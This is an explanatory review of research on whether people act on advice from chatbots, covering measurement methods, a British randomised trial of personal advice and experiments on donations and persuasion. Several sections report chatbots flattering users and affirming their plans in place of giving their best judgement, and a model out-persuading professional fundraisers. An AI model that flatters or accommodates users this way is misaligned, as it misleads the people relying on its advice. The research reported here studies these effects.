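# How advice from large language models changes what people do

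## What does it mean to follow a model's advice, and how is it measured?

A large language model (LLM, or "model" for short) is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to answer in ordinary language. Chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, are models that people can converse with. People use chatbots to write, translate and program, but also to get advice on things like whether to see a doctor about a cough, take a job in another city, sell shares or answer a message. Professionals also sometimes work from recommendations drafted by a model. Finding out whether this advice changes what people do takes experiments, and psychologists were running such experiments with human advisers long before chatbots existed.

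Advice is a suggestion about what someone should do, which that person, the advisee, may refuse. The adviser may be a model or a human. "Ibuprofen can irritate the stomach" is information, while "Take paracetamol instead" is advice because it suggests an action. Persuasion also suggests an action, but it serves someone else's goal, as when a charity uses a chatbot to raise donations, whatever the user came for. An automated decision, such as a bank's software turning down a loan, is not advice because the person affected cannot refuse it.

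Real cases can fall between these categories. When a shop's chatbot favours the shop's own brand, its text looks like advice but works as persuasion, and the customer may be unable to tell. A clerk who needs a supervisor's signature each time she rejects the software's recommendation is formally free to refuse it, but not in practice.

A person follows advice when they do what the adviser suggested, but they might have done it anyway. Suppose a chatbot suggests that a man with back pain see a physiotherapist, and he goes. His action matches the advice, but he may already have had an appointment. The advice changed what he did only if he would not have gone without it.

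### How many people ask

About half of American adults (49%) now use chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), which draws on a February survey of 5,119 people. One in five adults said they used chatbots for medical advice, one in five for diet and fitness information, and one in ten for emotional support or advice. Among employed adults, 38% used them for tasks at work.

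The share depends heavily on how the pollster asks. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), from the same organisation, reports on a June survey of 3,488 adults that listed eight possible reasons for using a chatbot for health, and 34% of adults gave at least one. Some of the rise from 20% may be real growth since February, but the longer list probably explains more of it. A quarter of adults said they used chatbots to diagnose symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. Of those two uses, only the second is clearly a request for advice in the strict sense.

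The laboratories' own records cover far more people, since OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) puts ChatGPT's users at more than 1 billion. The journalist Luis Rijo went through the data files that the company released in October. His article *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (2026) reports that "practical guidance" made up 28.1% of requests from individual accounts in September 2026 and has been the largest category since March 2025. The category is broad and includes tutoring, how-to questions, health and fitness. OpenAI also sorts messages by purpose. Its *How people are using ChatGPT* classed 49% of them as "asking" and concluded that people value ChatGPT most as an advisor. That conclusion is a stretch, because OpenAI (2026) defines asking as seeking information or advice, so a question about the capital of Peru counts the same as a question about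 leaving one's husband.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) comes closest to a strict count. Anthropic sampled 1 million conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. A classifier then picked out those in which people asked what they themselves should do in their personal lives, excluding requests for facts or general opinions. About 38,000 conversations, or 6%, qualified. Of these, 27% were about health and wellness, 26% about careers, 12% about relationships and 11% about personal finance. The 6% is not directly comparable with 28.1%, because Claude's users are not a cross-section of the public and a conversation is a bigger unit than a message, though the narrower definition probably explains much of the gap.

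In a companion article, *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (2026), Rijo reports that decision-making accounted for 21.6% of Americans' work requests to ChatGPT, more than any other work activity, and that requests for advice rose from 5.5% to 9.0% within a year. OpenAI's data exclude company accounts, where much professional use presumably happens.

All of these figures count requests for advice. Anthropic concedes that transcripts cannot show what people did after the chatbot answered.

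### The judge-advisor system

Laboratory studies of advice usually use the judge-advisor system, which goes back to work by Sniezek and Buckley in 1995 ("judge" is that literature's word for the advisee). The experimenter asks a question with a numerical answer that the advisee is unlikely to know exactly, such as how many coins a jar holds. The advisee writes down a first estimate, sees an estimate that an adviser made independently, and then gives a final estimate. As Bednarik and Schultze (2015) explain in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, the difference between the advisee's two estimates shows how far the advisee used the advice.

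Researchers express this as the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final} - \text{first}}{\text{advice} - \text{first}}$$

Suppose an advisee first guesses 100 coins, the adviser says 200, and the advisee settles on 130. The weight of advice is (130 − 100) / (200 − 100) = 0.3. An advisee who stays at 100 scores 0, and one who moves to 200 scores 1.

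The weight of advice is unreliable when the advice is close to the first estimate, because the formula divides by the difference between them. If the first estimate is 100 and the advice is 102, a final estimate of 105 gives a weight of 2.5 and a final estimate of 99 gives −0.5, although the estimate changed little in either case. If the advice is exactly 100, the formula divides by zero. A few such trials can distort the average of a whole experiment, so researchers commonly drop them or cap the values at 0 and 1. Both fixes lose information. An adviser who confirms the advisee's guess may make her much surer of it and readier to act on it, a change that confidence ratings can measure but the weight of advice does not. *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System* (Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt, 2025) describes experiments in which students estimated air distances between European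 capitals and, at least in the first experiment, rated their confidence in each estimate on a seven-point scale.

An average weight can also mislead about what individuals do. Bednarik and Schultze review earlier experiments in which advisees kept their own estimate or adopted the adviser's outright in close to half of cases, took the plain average in about a fifth, and landed somewhere else in the rest. A mean weight of 0.3 might come from people who each shift a little, or from seven people in ten who ignore the advice and three who adopt it outright. The difference matters if the advice is wrong, because in the second case three people in ten adopt the whole error.

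As for what the weight ought to be, the answer for two equally good estimates is 0.5. Suppose that adviser and advisee both make independent errors that average out to zero, and that the variance of those errors (their average squared size) is σ² for each. A final estimate that gives the advice a weight of *w* then has an error variance of

$$(1-w)^2\sigma^2 + w^2\sigma^2$$

This equals σ² when *w* is 0 or 1 and reaches its minimum, half of σ², when *w* is 0.5. Averaging helps because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. If the jar holds 160 coins, the estimates of 100 and 200 miss by 60 and 40, while their average of 150 misses by 10.

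The best weight to give advice is the advisee's error variance divided by the sum of the advisee's and adviser's error variances. Bednarik and Schultze give the example of an advisee whose error variance is three times the adviser's, in which case the advice deserves a weight of 0.75. If the two are equally accurate, a weight of 0.3 leaves 58% of the advisee's original error variance and the best weight leaves 50%, so the advisee still gets most of the available benefit. If the adviser's typical error is a third the size of the advisee's, the best weight is 0.9, which leaves 10% of the variance, while a weight of 0.3 leaves 50%. Advisees who always move about a third of the way towards the advice therefore lose little with a peer but a lot with a much better adviser, as a strong model may well be.

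People tend to give their own opinion too much weight relative to advice, which Schultze and colleagues list among the most robust findings of this research. This can happen when people misjudge their own ability or the adviser's. In Bednarik and Schultze's model, an advisee who is exactly as good as the adviser, but believes that her own error variance is only a third of the adviser's, will give the advice a weight of 0.25.

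The benchmark of 0.5 assumes that the user's estimate and the model's are independent, but in conversations with chatbots they often aren't. A user who writes "I'm fairly sure it's about 100, what do you think?" has told the model their estimate before it answers. If the model then shifts its answer towards 100, averaging the two estimates removes less error than it would if they were independent.

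### Four ways to observe following

The weight of advice works only for questions with numerical answers, and most of what people ask chatbots has none. If the question is whether to accept a job, researchers can't measure how far an answer moves toward the advice, so they count how many people switch. They also have to choose how to observe the switch.

The simplest way to measure whether people followed advice is to ask them afterwards what they did. For private matters, self-report is often the only measure available, since researchers can't observe whether a woman had a difficult conversation with her brother. The UK AI Security Institute's trial of personal advice relies on self-report for similar reasons. But people forget, and they may want to look consistent or please the researcher. Self-reports are even less reliable when the advice is vague, because nearly anyone can claim to have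 followed "try to be more open with him".

Self-report at least concerns an action, whereas stated trust (what people say about an adviser's reliability) and ratings of helpfulness do not. In the survey by Kikuchi and colleagues, 95% of those who used chatbots for health called the information at least somewhat helpful. Some of them may have changed a treatment because of it, and others may have carried on as before.

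Asking people to revise an answer after receiving advice, as in the judge-advisor system, lets researchers measure the shift exactly without relying on participants' memory. But the answers have no real consequences for the participants. In the first experiment of Schultze and colleagues, students received five euros for taking part and nothing extra for a better guess at the distance from Paris to Madrid. Participants also receive advice whether or not they want it, and they may be reluctant to abandon an answer they have just given. So people could give more or less weight to advice about air distances than to advice about a mole on their back.

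An incentivised choice gives participants a stake in the outcome, usually money. For example, they might read a model's recommendation, divide a sum between two investments and keep the proceeds. This shows that people will act on advice when a mistake would leave them worse off, which self-reports and revised answers cannot show. However, the sums are usually small and the experiment takes place in one sitting, so the results don't establish that people would follow a model's advice on larger decisions, such as how to invest a pension.

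Field records document decisions with real consequences, such as the prescription a doctor issued, the trade an investor placed, or the application an official approved. Often, being in a study hasn't affected how people behaved. But the records seldom include the decision-maker's opinion before the advice came in. If a doctor orders the scan that the software recommended, the log shows agreement, even though the doctor might have ordered the scan anyway. Records also exist only where an institution keeps them, so they cover hospital prescriptions but not personal decisions such as whether to apologize.

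A rate of advice-following means little unless the reader knows how it was measured, because the measures capture different things. For example, most participants in one trial might report following a chatbot's advice, while the average weight of advice in another experiment is 0.3. These results need not conflict.

### What people would have done anyway

Comparing people who use chatbots with people who don't is a poor way to learn what the advice does, because the two groups differ in other ways. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 60% of adults who are more excited than concerned about AI use chatbots for health, compared with 21% of those who are more concerned than excited. Users are also more likely to be under 50, to have a degree and to have a high income. If users were healthier, these differences might explain it instead of the chatbot. Random assignment addresses this problem by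 letting chance decide who receives the advice. With enough participants, the groups will be alike on average in age, income, enthusiasm for AI and everything else, including traits nobody measured.

The study also needs a control group. If a chatbot advises 100 people with certain symptoms to see a doctor and 75 go, the rate of following is 75%. But if 60 out of 100 similar people go without any advice, the advice led only 15 people to go, and the other 60 would have gone anyway.

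People who get advice also spend time on the problem and think about it a second time, and either could change their decision. A control group that does nothing can't rule out these explanations. An active control group can, because it does a similar activity without getting the advice being tested. Schultze and colleagues used one in their first experiment. All 189 participants in the analysis began with ten practice questions, answering each one, thinking again and making a second estimate. On the next twenty questions, two of the three groups saw an earlier participant's estimate before answering the second time. The third group continued to answer twice without advice. Since everybody made the same number of estimates, practice alone could not explain why one group improved more than another. In a chatbot trial where one group gets advice for twenty minutes, an active control group might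 talk to the same chatbot about a hobby for the same length of time.

Their results also show an effect that the weight of advice misses. Across three experiments, advice improved people's first estimates on later questions of the same kind, particularly when the advice was good. The weight of advice counts only movement away from the first estimate, so in a long session it leaves out the influence that earlier advice has already had on that estimate.

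The choice of control group determines what a study measures. Anthropic says it cannot tell from its transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom people would have asked instead. A comparison with no advice can test whether Claude changed minds. Whether people are better off for having chatbots depends more on whom they would have asked, so the fair comparison may be a search engine, a friend or a professional. For some users it may be nobody, since Anthropic also found people telling Claude that they had come because they could not reach or afford a professional.

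### Following too much and too little

Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. To measure either, researchers need to know the correct answer, because the overall rate at which people follow advice combines cases where it was right with cases where it was wrong.

Suppose two employees each receive 100 recommendations from a model, 80 of them right, and each follows 80. One follows exactly the 80 right ones. The other chooses at random and, on average, accepts 16 wrong recommendations (over-reliance) and rejects 16 right ones (under-reliance). An intervention that makes staff more sceptical of all advice would reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance, so a study that reports only one of the two gives an incomplete picture. For judgement calls, where the evidence leaves more than one defensible option, neither term strictly applies,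 and researchers can measure only how much the advice changed people's decisions.

Algorithm aversion means giving advice less weight because it comes from a machine. Low weight on a model's advice is not enough to show it, because people also discount advice from other people. Even when people give a model's advice less weight than a person's, the reason may be that the model's advice was worse or more clumsily worded. To isolate the effect of the source, researchers can give identical advice to two randomly assigned groups, telling one that it came from a model and the other that it came from a person. Any difference in weight then comes from the label. Experiments that measured this have not all found a difference in the same direction.

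## Do people act on personal advice from a chatbot, and are they better off?

The most direct evidence on personal advice comes from a randomised trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 British adults talked to a chatbot for 20 minutes. Two to three weeks later, the researchers asked them what they had done and how they felt.

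Other research assesses only how good the advice looks. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), experienced advice-givers rated answers to people's questions about well-being and ranked them by likely long-term benefit. These rankings are predictions by people who won't be following the advice themselves.

### How the trial worked

The researchers recruited participants in July 2025 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and the sample broadly matched the UK census. Each participant chose a topic (health, careers or relationships) and answered 16 questions about it, such as whether they often had difficulty sleeping or were overdue for promotion. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to nine groups. Everyone talked to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024 that was still among the most popular. Eight groups, totalling 2,046 people, discussed a personal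 issue. The ninth, a control group of 256 people, discussed a hobby or interest.

The eight advice groups covered every combination of three choices about the model's instructions:

- **Safety.** The model received either a brief instruction to keep the user safe or a long list of rules, which included giving only evidence-based advice and referring people to experts where necessary.
- **Actionability.** The model was to act like a good friend and give any advice that might help, or like a skilled counsellor or physician and give specific steps.
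- **Personalisation.** The model either did or did not receive information about the user, namely demographic details and questionnaire answers.

Each choice in this design splits the advice groups into two halves of about a thousand people that differ, on average, only in that instruction. However, the actionability instruction changed the model's role as well as the kind of advice, so either could have caused an effect. The personalisation comparison is also less clear-cut, because even without personalisation the model was given the participant's answer to a question about the chosen topic, which indicated roughly what the problem was.

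Participants knew they were talking to a model, and the researchers told them to treat its advice with caution. About 95% came back for the follow-up, at similar rates in every group, so dropouts are unlikely to explain the results.

### What the 75% means

At the follow-up, 75.6% of people in the advice groups reported following the advice. In the control group, 59.5% reported following advice from their conversation about a hobby. The difference is 16 percentage points (95% interval: 10 to 22).

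The 75% figure alone is weak evidence of the chatbot's influence, because some people would have taken the same steps anyway. It also counts a person who tried one small suggestion the same as a person who carried out a whole plan. The control group shows how readily people answer yes. Nobody in that group had asked for help with a problem, but GPT-4o still made about 0.4 suggestions per exchange, and six in ten people said they had followed them.

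Participants were randomly assigned a topic, so the 16-point difference is an effect of the conversation. Discussing a personal issue with an advising chatbot led more people to report following advice than discussing a hobby did. The difference doesn't show that 16 in 100 people did something they otherwise wouldn't have. Measuring that would require a control group with the same problems and no advice, but this control group received advice about hobbies. The advice on personal issues may have changed what far more than 16 in 100 people did if most had never considered the steps the model suggested, or fewer if most had already planned them.

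The amount of advice may also explain some of the difference. GPT-4o gave considerably more advice in the advice groups, and people who receive more suggestions are more likely to follow at least one. For example, if people had a 20% chance of following each suggestion, independently of the others, 67% of those who received five would follow at least one. Within the advice groups, though, followers had received only slightly denser advice than non-followers, so quantity is probably not the whole explanation.

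Participants who found the advice more surprising were more likely to report following it, which suggests that some of the advice people acted on was not something they had already planned to do. The strongest predictor of following the advice in the same analysis was people's stated intention to do so right after the conversation.

Luettgau and colleagues also see no sign of algorithm aversion in their results, but the trial could not have detected it because nobody received the same advice from a person. A friend's suggestions might have done better or worse than 75%.

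The team has since extended the trial. The technology columnist 山下 (Yamashita, 2026) reports in *AIに人生相談、約8割が言われた通り行動 でも幸福度上がらず 英研究機関が6000人調査* that the newer version covers 6,474 British adults, who talked to GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B or Gemini 3 Pro. Between 74.6% and 79.3% of those who discussed a personal issue reported following the advice, compared with 55.4% of those who discussed hobbies. The gap is 19 to 24 points, somewhat larger than before. The extension is not an independent replication, because the same team ran it and the new sample probably includes the original participants. But it makes it unlikely that the result was specific to GPT-4o.

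### Which advice people followed, and who followed it

Of the three choices about the model's instructions, only personalisation detectably changed how often participants reported following the advice, raising the rate from 73.6% to 77.7%. The interval for this effect is 0.2 to 8 percentage points, so the true effect could be close to zero. Participants supplied only some background information before a single conversation, whereas a commercial chatbot may remember months of conversations. Luettgau and colleagues therefore suggest that the effect could be larger in ordinary use. This is plausible, but it can't be established from this trial.

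How often people followed the advice also varied with the severity of their problem, which the researchers measured by combining the participant's own rating with a model's rating based on the transcript. People followed advice most often for problems of intermediate severity and less often for milder or more severe ones, though 62% still reported following it at the very high end. Minor problems may not be worth the effort and severe ones may be hard to act on, but this explanation is a guess because the researchers couldn't assign people to have worse problems.

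The stakes of advice can differ from the severity of the problem, since a serious problem can lead to a harmless suggestion, such as keeping a diary. A model rated the stakes of the main piece of advice by how consequential it was, how hard it would be to reverse and how long it would take to carry out. The researchers found no detectable relationship between the stakes and whether people followed the advice, and more than 60% of people reported following advice with high or very high stakes. They conclude that people do not adjust their reliance to the possible consequences.

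That conclusion is stronger than the data support. The estimate suggested that people followed advice less at higher stakes, and its interval (−0.17 to 0.01) only just included zero. Most conversations were about fairly low-stakes matters, so the trial provides little information about the decisions that worry people most. According to *AIに人生相談した結果？*, a summary of the extended trial on the Japanese personal website ぱふぅ家のホームページ (2026), the rate of following advice fell slightly as matters became more important but stayed above 65% for high-stakes advice. Following high-stakes advice isn't necessarily a mistake. If a chatbot urges someone to have a lump examined, the high stakes should make them more willing to go. Whether people are too trusting depends on whether the advice was good, and the trial did not compare how often people followed good and bad advice.

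People reported following health advice 73.0% of the time, relationship advice 70.5% and career advice 64.8%. Only the difference between health and careers was statistically clear, and it may arise because someone can go to bed earlier the same night, while changing jobs usually takes longer than three weeks. All three rates are below the overall 75.6%, probably because the researchers calculated them on a different set of participants, so they are more useful for comparing topics than as absolute levels.

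Religious believers, younger people and experienced chatbot users were more likely to report following the advice. Education and gender made no detectable difference. Overall, 75% reported following it, and the estimate for religion implies roughly 79% among believers and 70% among everyone else. That gap is bigger than the one personalisation produced. The reasons for these differences are unknown. These groups may be more open to advice in general, or may have brought problems that were easier to solve.

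The researchers also had a model grade the transcripts for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with, flatter or reassure users instead of giving one's best judgement. The overall score did not predict whether people followed the advice, but when the researchers later split it into components, flattery and approval-seeking did. This analysis was exploratory, and the influence might run the other way, since someone enthusiastic about changing their life gives a chatbot more to praise.

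### Whether people felt better

Participants filled in questionnaires on mood, depression, anxiety, sleep, physical symptoms and social life before the conversation, right after it and at the follow-up. The researchers combined the answers into a well-being score. The table shows differences in how much the score had changed since before the conversation, with 95% intervals. The units are roughly standard deviations, so 0.1 is about a tenth of the typical spread between people.

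| Comparison | Right after | Two to three weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Personal advice vs hobbies | −0.09 (−0.15 to −0.03) | −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04) |
| Personalised advice vs hobbies | −0.07 (−0.13 to −0.01) | 0.00 (−0.06 to 0.06) |
| Followed vs did not, advice groups | 0.05 (0.01 to 0.09) | 0.11 (0.06 to 0.15) |
| Followed vs did not, hobby group | 0.13 (0.03 to 0.24) | 0.17 (0.06 to 0.28) |

Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal issue had slightly lower well-being than those who had discussed a hobby. Luettgau and colleagues summarise this as advice temporarily reducing well-being, but the comparison group had just spent 20 minutes talking about something they enjoy. In the extended trial, according to ぱふぅ家のホームページ, well-being rose in both groups immediately after the conversation. People who talked about their problems apparently gained less, so the difference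 is hardly evidence that the advice hurt them.

The difference had disappeared by the follow-up. The interval is narrow and excludes an average benefit of more than about 0.04 over a chat about hobbies. Yamashita reports the same pattern for the extended trial, with a difference right after the conversation and none a few weeks later.

The trial compared advice with chats about hobbies, though, and had no group without a chat, so it cannot show directly whether advice was better than nothing. Since both groups had returned to about their starting level, any lasting benefit would mean that the conversations had prevented a decline. The broad score could also miss a narrow improvement, such as better sleep, because it also covers work, friendships and mood. But when the researchers asked participants whether the advice they had followed had made them feel better, the advice groups and the hobby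 group gave similar answers.

Personalisation helped a little here as well. At the follow-up, people given personalised advice scored 0.05 higher than those given non-personalised advice, which brought them level with the hobby group. In a later study over several sessions, *Tailored to you* (2026), personalisation made no difference to participants' general self-efficacy, their belief that they can manage what they set out to do.

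Averages can miss harm to a few people, so the researchers also counted how many participants moved into the clinical range on short screening questionnaires for depression and anxiety, or got markedly worse on them. About 6% to 8% of each group met one of these criteria, including the group that talked about hobbies. Symptoms fluctuate over a few weeks, and the advice did not detectably increase the share of people who got worse.

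### Why the followers' better well-being is only a correlation

People who reported following the advice had improved more by the follow-up than people who didn't, but this doesn't show that following the advice helped. Participants were randomly assigned to receive advice or not, but they decided for themselves whether to follow it. Those who did may have been more motivated to change their lives, or their problems may have already been easing. Feeling better may also have made the advice easier to follow, for example if it was to start exercising. And some participants may have reported both following the advice and feeling better because they thought the researchers hoped to hear it.

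The timing of the improvement is another reason to doubt that following the advice caused it. Right after the conversation, people who later followed the advice were already doing better than those who did not. They could not yet have carried out most of it, so following it did not cause this early gap. The gap was 0.05 in the advice groups, nearly half of the eventual 0.11, and 0.13 in the hobby group, out of an eventual 0.17.

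Comparing the randomised groups can't answer the question either, because the effect would be too small to detect. If following advice raises well-being by 0.11, the 16 extra followers per 100 people in the advice groups, compared with the hobby group, would raise the average by only about 0.02 (0.16 × 0.11). The trial could not have distinguished that from zero. By the same arithmetic, the benefit of personalisation did not come from extra following, since four more followers per 100 would add less than 0.005, a tenth of the observed 0.05. A better test would give everyone advice and then send reminders to a random half. If the reminders made many more people follow the advice, and those people's well-being improved, there would be much stronger evidence that the advice itself helps.

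### How far the results carry

A smaller model, trained on professionals' ratings of harmful advice, checked each of GPT-4o's replies before participants saw it and had GPT-4o rewrite any that it flagged. The researchers later reviewed the flagged replies and judged 0.09% of all replies potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one of these. For the extended trial, ぱふぅ家のホームページ reports 0.33% of replies and 73 people.

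These rates are low, but they count only what the filter caught. The filter was 96% accurate in tests, but those tests excluded examples from the middle of the harm scale and those on which the professionals disagreed most. Before these exclusions, the professionals' agreement was only slight to fair, and it was lowest on mental health. So the trial's finding of no detectable harm applies to a chatbot with an extra safeguard, used by people from the general population. It doesn't cover people in a mental health crisis, who might react differently to the same reply.

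Participants also had only one conversation, at the researchers' request, and people who seek advice on their own initiative may get more out of it. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) tested longer use by having participants talk to ChatGPT every day for 28 days about personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. As the title indicates, the support was better only when chosen. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to one of three kinds of chatbot or to a group with no chatbot, which the British trial lacked. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal advice over three weeks. The harm named in the title is to people's relationships with each other, and it would be unlikely to show up in a study of one 20-minute conversation.

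Habitual use may have other social downsides. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 625 active ChatGPT users give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Those who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely than those who stopped for one day, and saw more people in person. Most of them used AI mainly for productivity, so this is not a finding about advice. But some turned to other people for help they would otherwise have sought from AI, and asking a friend for advice about a job also means spending time with that friend.

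A purpose-built AI tool has produced better results. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial at several institutions, students who used the tool had a steeper fall in loneliness over a semester than the control group and did better on some measures of positive mood. The trial differed from the British study in its tool, users and length, and it is unclear which of these explains the better results. The British result is best read as a finding about one conversation with a general-purpose chatbot.

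The most serious limitation of the 75.6% figure is that it is self-reported. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) analysed the chat histories of 52 people and found that they were often unaware of how they relied on models for subjective personal questions. People who don't notice a model's influence will under-report it. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026) observed people's donations instead of asking about them afterwards. Participants rated the chatbot as more trustworthy and convincing than a human adviser, but whichever adviser they talked to, they gave no more or less than people who had received no advice.

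## Does advice change choices when real money is at stake?

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations but neither changes incentivised behaviour* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports the donation experiment from the end of the last section. The experiment recorded what people did with real money after discussing the decision with a chatbot or another person, so it did not depend on self-report.

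### A £97 prize and someone to discuss it with

The experiment had 572 participants, of whom 423 made a decision and the rest served as advisers. Each decision-maker entered a lottery for £97 and chose in advance how much of the prize to keep and how much to donate to the Against Malaria Foundation. The researchers promised to carry out the choice of anyone who won. They randomly assigned each decision-maker to chat by text with ChatGPT-5.5 before choosing, chat by text with another participant before choosing, or choose without talking to anyone.

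The researchers described the decision to the model and instructed it to stay on topic, but did not instruct it to favour any particular split. They gave the human advisers much the same instructions. They told participants truthfully whether their adviser was a model or a person, but only 64% of those with a human adviser believed it. The main results were the same among those who did.

People gave £25.8 on average after talking to the model, £28.3 after talking to another participant, and £30.4 after getting no advice. None of these differences was statistically significant, and advice did not detectably change how confident people were in their decisions.

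Participants' opinions of the two kinds of adviser differed far more than their donations did. On a seven-point scale, they rated the model's trustworthiness at 5.64 and the human advisers' at 4.35, and they found the model's advice much more convincing. Both gaps were about 0.9 standard deviations, which is large for a psychology experiment. Participants also said that the model had changed their minds slightly more than the human advisers had. There is no sign in the donations that the model was more influential, although a survey alone would have suggested it was.

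### How strong is the evidence for no effect?

A difference may not be significant because there is no effect or because the experiment was too small to detect one. Maier and colleagues calculated Bayes factors to help tell these explanations apart. Here, a Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are if the groups do not differ than if they do. A factor of 1 favours neither, and by convention a factor between 3 and 10 is moderate evidence that the groups do not differ.

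| Comparison | Difference in average donation | Bayes factor for no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Model vs no advice | −£4.6 | 2.37 |
| Model vs human adviser | −£2.5 | 5.21 |
| Human adviser vs no advice | −£2.1 | 5.92 |

If an effect and no effect were equally likely beforehand, the probability of no effect is now about 70% for the model's advice against no advice, and about 85% for the other two comparisons. The evidence for no effect is therefore weakest on whether the model's advice changed donations at all. The researchers also had not preregistered these tests (committed to them publicly before collecting the data). They used a standard default alternative hypothesis, which assumes that any effect has a 50% chance of being larger than 0.7 standard deviations, so a small real effect can look like evidence for no effect.

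Based on the reported test statistics, the effect of talking to the model could plausibly range from a £10 decrease to a £1 increase in the average donation, compared with no advice. The model very probably didn't make people much more generous, but it could have cut donations by as much as a third.

An average can also hide changes in opposite directions. After the chat, five people changed their donation by more than £50, and four of them lowered it. Most people stayed closer to the provisional amount that the researchers had asked them to name before the chat. Naming an amount may have made them less willing to change it, and the group without advice did not have to name one.

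### What the model suggested

Maier and colleagues think the advisers' suggestions may explain the result. The model suggested an amount in 64% of its conversations, compared with 33% for the human advisers. The average suggestions were nearly identical, at £36.7 from the model and £35.9 from people. Yet when the researchers asked the model to make the decision itself, without a conversation, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 queries.

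Their explanation is that the human advisers came from the same pool as the decision-makers and so had similar amounts in mind, while the model arrived at similar amounts by accommodating the user. If someone says they are thinking of giving £20, a model that builds on that figure will probably recommend an amount close to it, whatever it would have chosen alone. Safety tests that question a model in isolation can therefore mispredict which way it would steer people. Here, such a test would have predicted a strong push towards giving everything away.

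The transcripts fit this explanation. The researchers used a model to code them for sycophancy, and it classified ChatGPT as affirming what the user was doing in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. ChatGPT never challenged the user outright, and human advisers did so in only 3% of conversations. Some of the gap in affirmation may be due to length. The coding counted advice that merely built on the user's plan as affirming it, and a person who types two short replies has little opportunity to do that. Human advisers wrote 65 words per conversation, compared with 525 for ChatGPT.

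Accommodation explains why the two advice groups gave similar amounts. Neither gave more than the group without advice, even though the model's average suggestion was £6.3 above what that group gave. But if 64% of people received such a suggestion and gave it a weight of 0.3, the average donation would rise by only about £1.20 (0.64 × 0.3 × £6.3), which an experiment of this size could not detect. People may therefore have given the advice about as much weight as people usually do, without any visible change in donations.

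### A model told to raise money

In one of the four experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 competed against 18 professional canvassers to raise money for the charity Save the Children. The researchers told the model to persuade people to donate by giving concrete facts about what individual donations achieve. They paid the canvassers £140 an hour, with prizes of up to £1,000 for the best. The canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023.

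In one experiment, 2,888 people each had one text conversation, typically about ten minutes long, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to donate. The researchers didn't tell them whether they were talking to a person or a model. A control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic.

The model raised donations by 21.3 pence per person compared with the control group, and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence has a 95% interval of 11.3 to 18.1, so the model clearly raised more than the canvassers did. The claim that it did "more than three times" as well is less certain, because the canvassers' effect could have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The model persuaded more people to give something, and those who gave also gave more. When the researchers offered the same people a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither the model nor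 the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they donated.

The model's lead over human fundraisers was much smaller in an experiment without conversation. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), 658 people divided real bonus money among six written appeals. Appeals by a model raised more than appeals by people, but authorship explained only about 0.2% of the variation in donations. The two results are not directly comparable, because the human writers may have been better or worse than the canvassers, but they suggest that much of a model's advantage may depend on responding to the person.

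### Held to human length and speed

Hackenburg and colleagues looked for the source of the advantage in their other experiments, which measured opinions on British policy questions instead of donations. Models shifted opinions by about 14 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about an unrelated topic. Ordinary participants shifted them by 4.7 points, and elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, shifted them by 8.3.

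Forty-three of the debaters then came back for about eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the model that had beaten them, see how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's opinion, and look up what the model would have said at any point. Afterwards they shifted opinions by 9.7 points, still 4.1 points less than the models did in the same experiment.

In a separate group, the researchers limited the models to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. The debaters had originally written about 54 words per message and taken 95 seconds over each, while the models wrote 294 words in under a second. Under these limits, the models' advantage over the coached debaters disappeared, with a difference of 0.0 points (−1.7 to 1.6).

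The constraint also cut the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and model persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far opinions shifted, so the volume of information is a plausible cause. But the constraint changed length, speed and the number of claims at once, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Long, instant replies may also leave people less time to think of objections.

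The same explanation is doubtful for donations. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which information-dense conversations did less to get people to take political action. In the £97 experiment, ChatGPT-5.5 wrote eight times as many words as the human advisers and shared facts about the charity more often, without raising donations.

### Advice that people only read

Using written advice instead of a conversation lets researchers control exactly what people see. Leib and colleagues, cited by Maier and colleagues, published an experiment of this kind on cheating in 2024. About 1,800 participants rolled a die in private and reported the result, knowing that a higher number would earn them more if the researchers picked them for payment. Honest reports would have averaged about 3.5. Participants who received no advice reported an average of 3.98, so some people lied even without advice.

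Among people who read a text encouraging them to lie, the average rose to about 4.6, whether the text came from a person or from GPT-J, an early language model that is very weak by today's standards. Texts encouraging honesty left the average almost unchanged, at 4.00 when the model wrote them and 3.92 when a person did. Telling participants whether a person or the model had written the text made no detectable difference.

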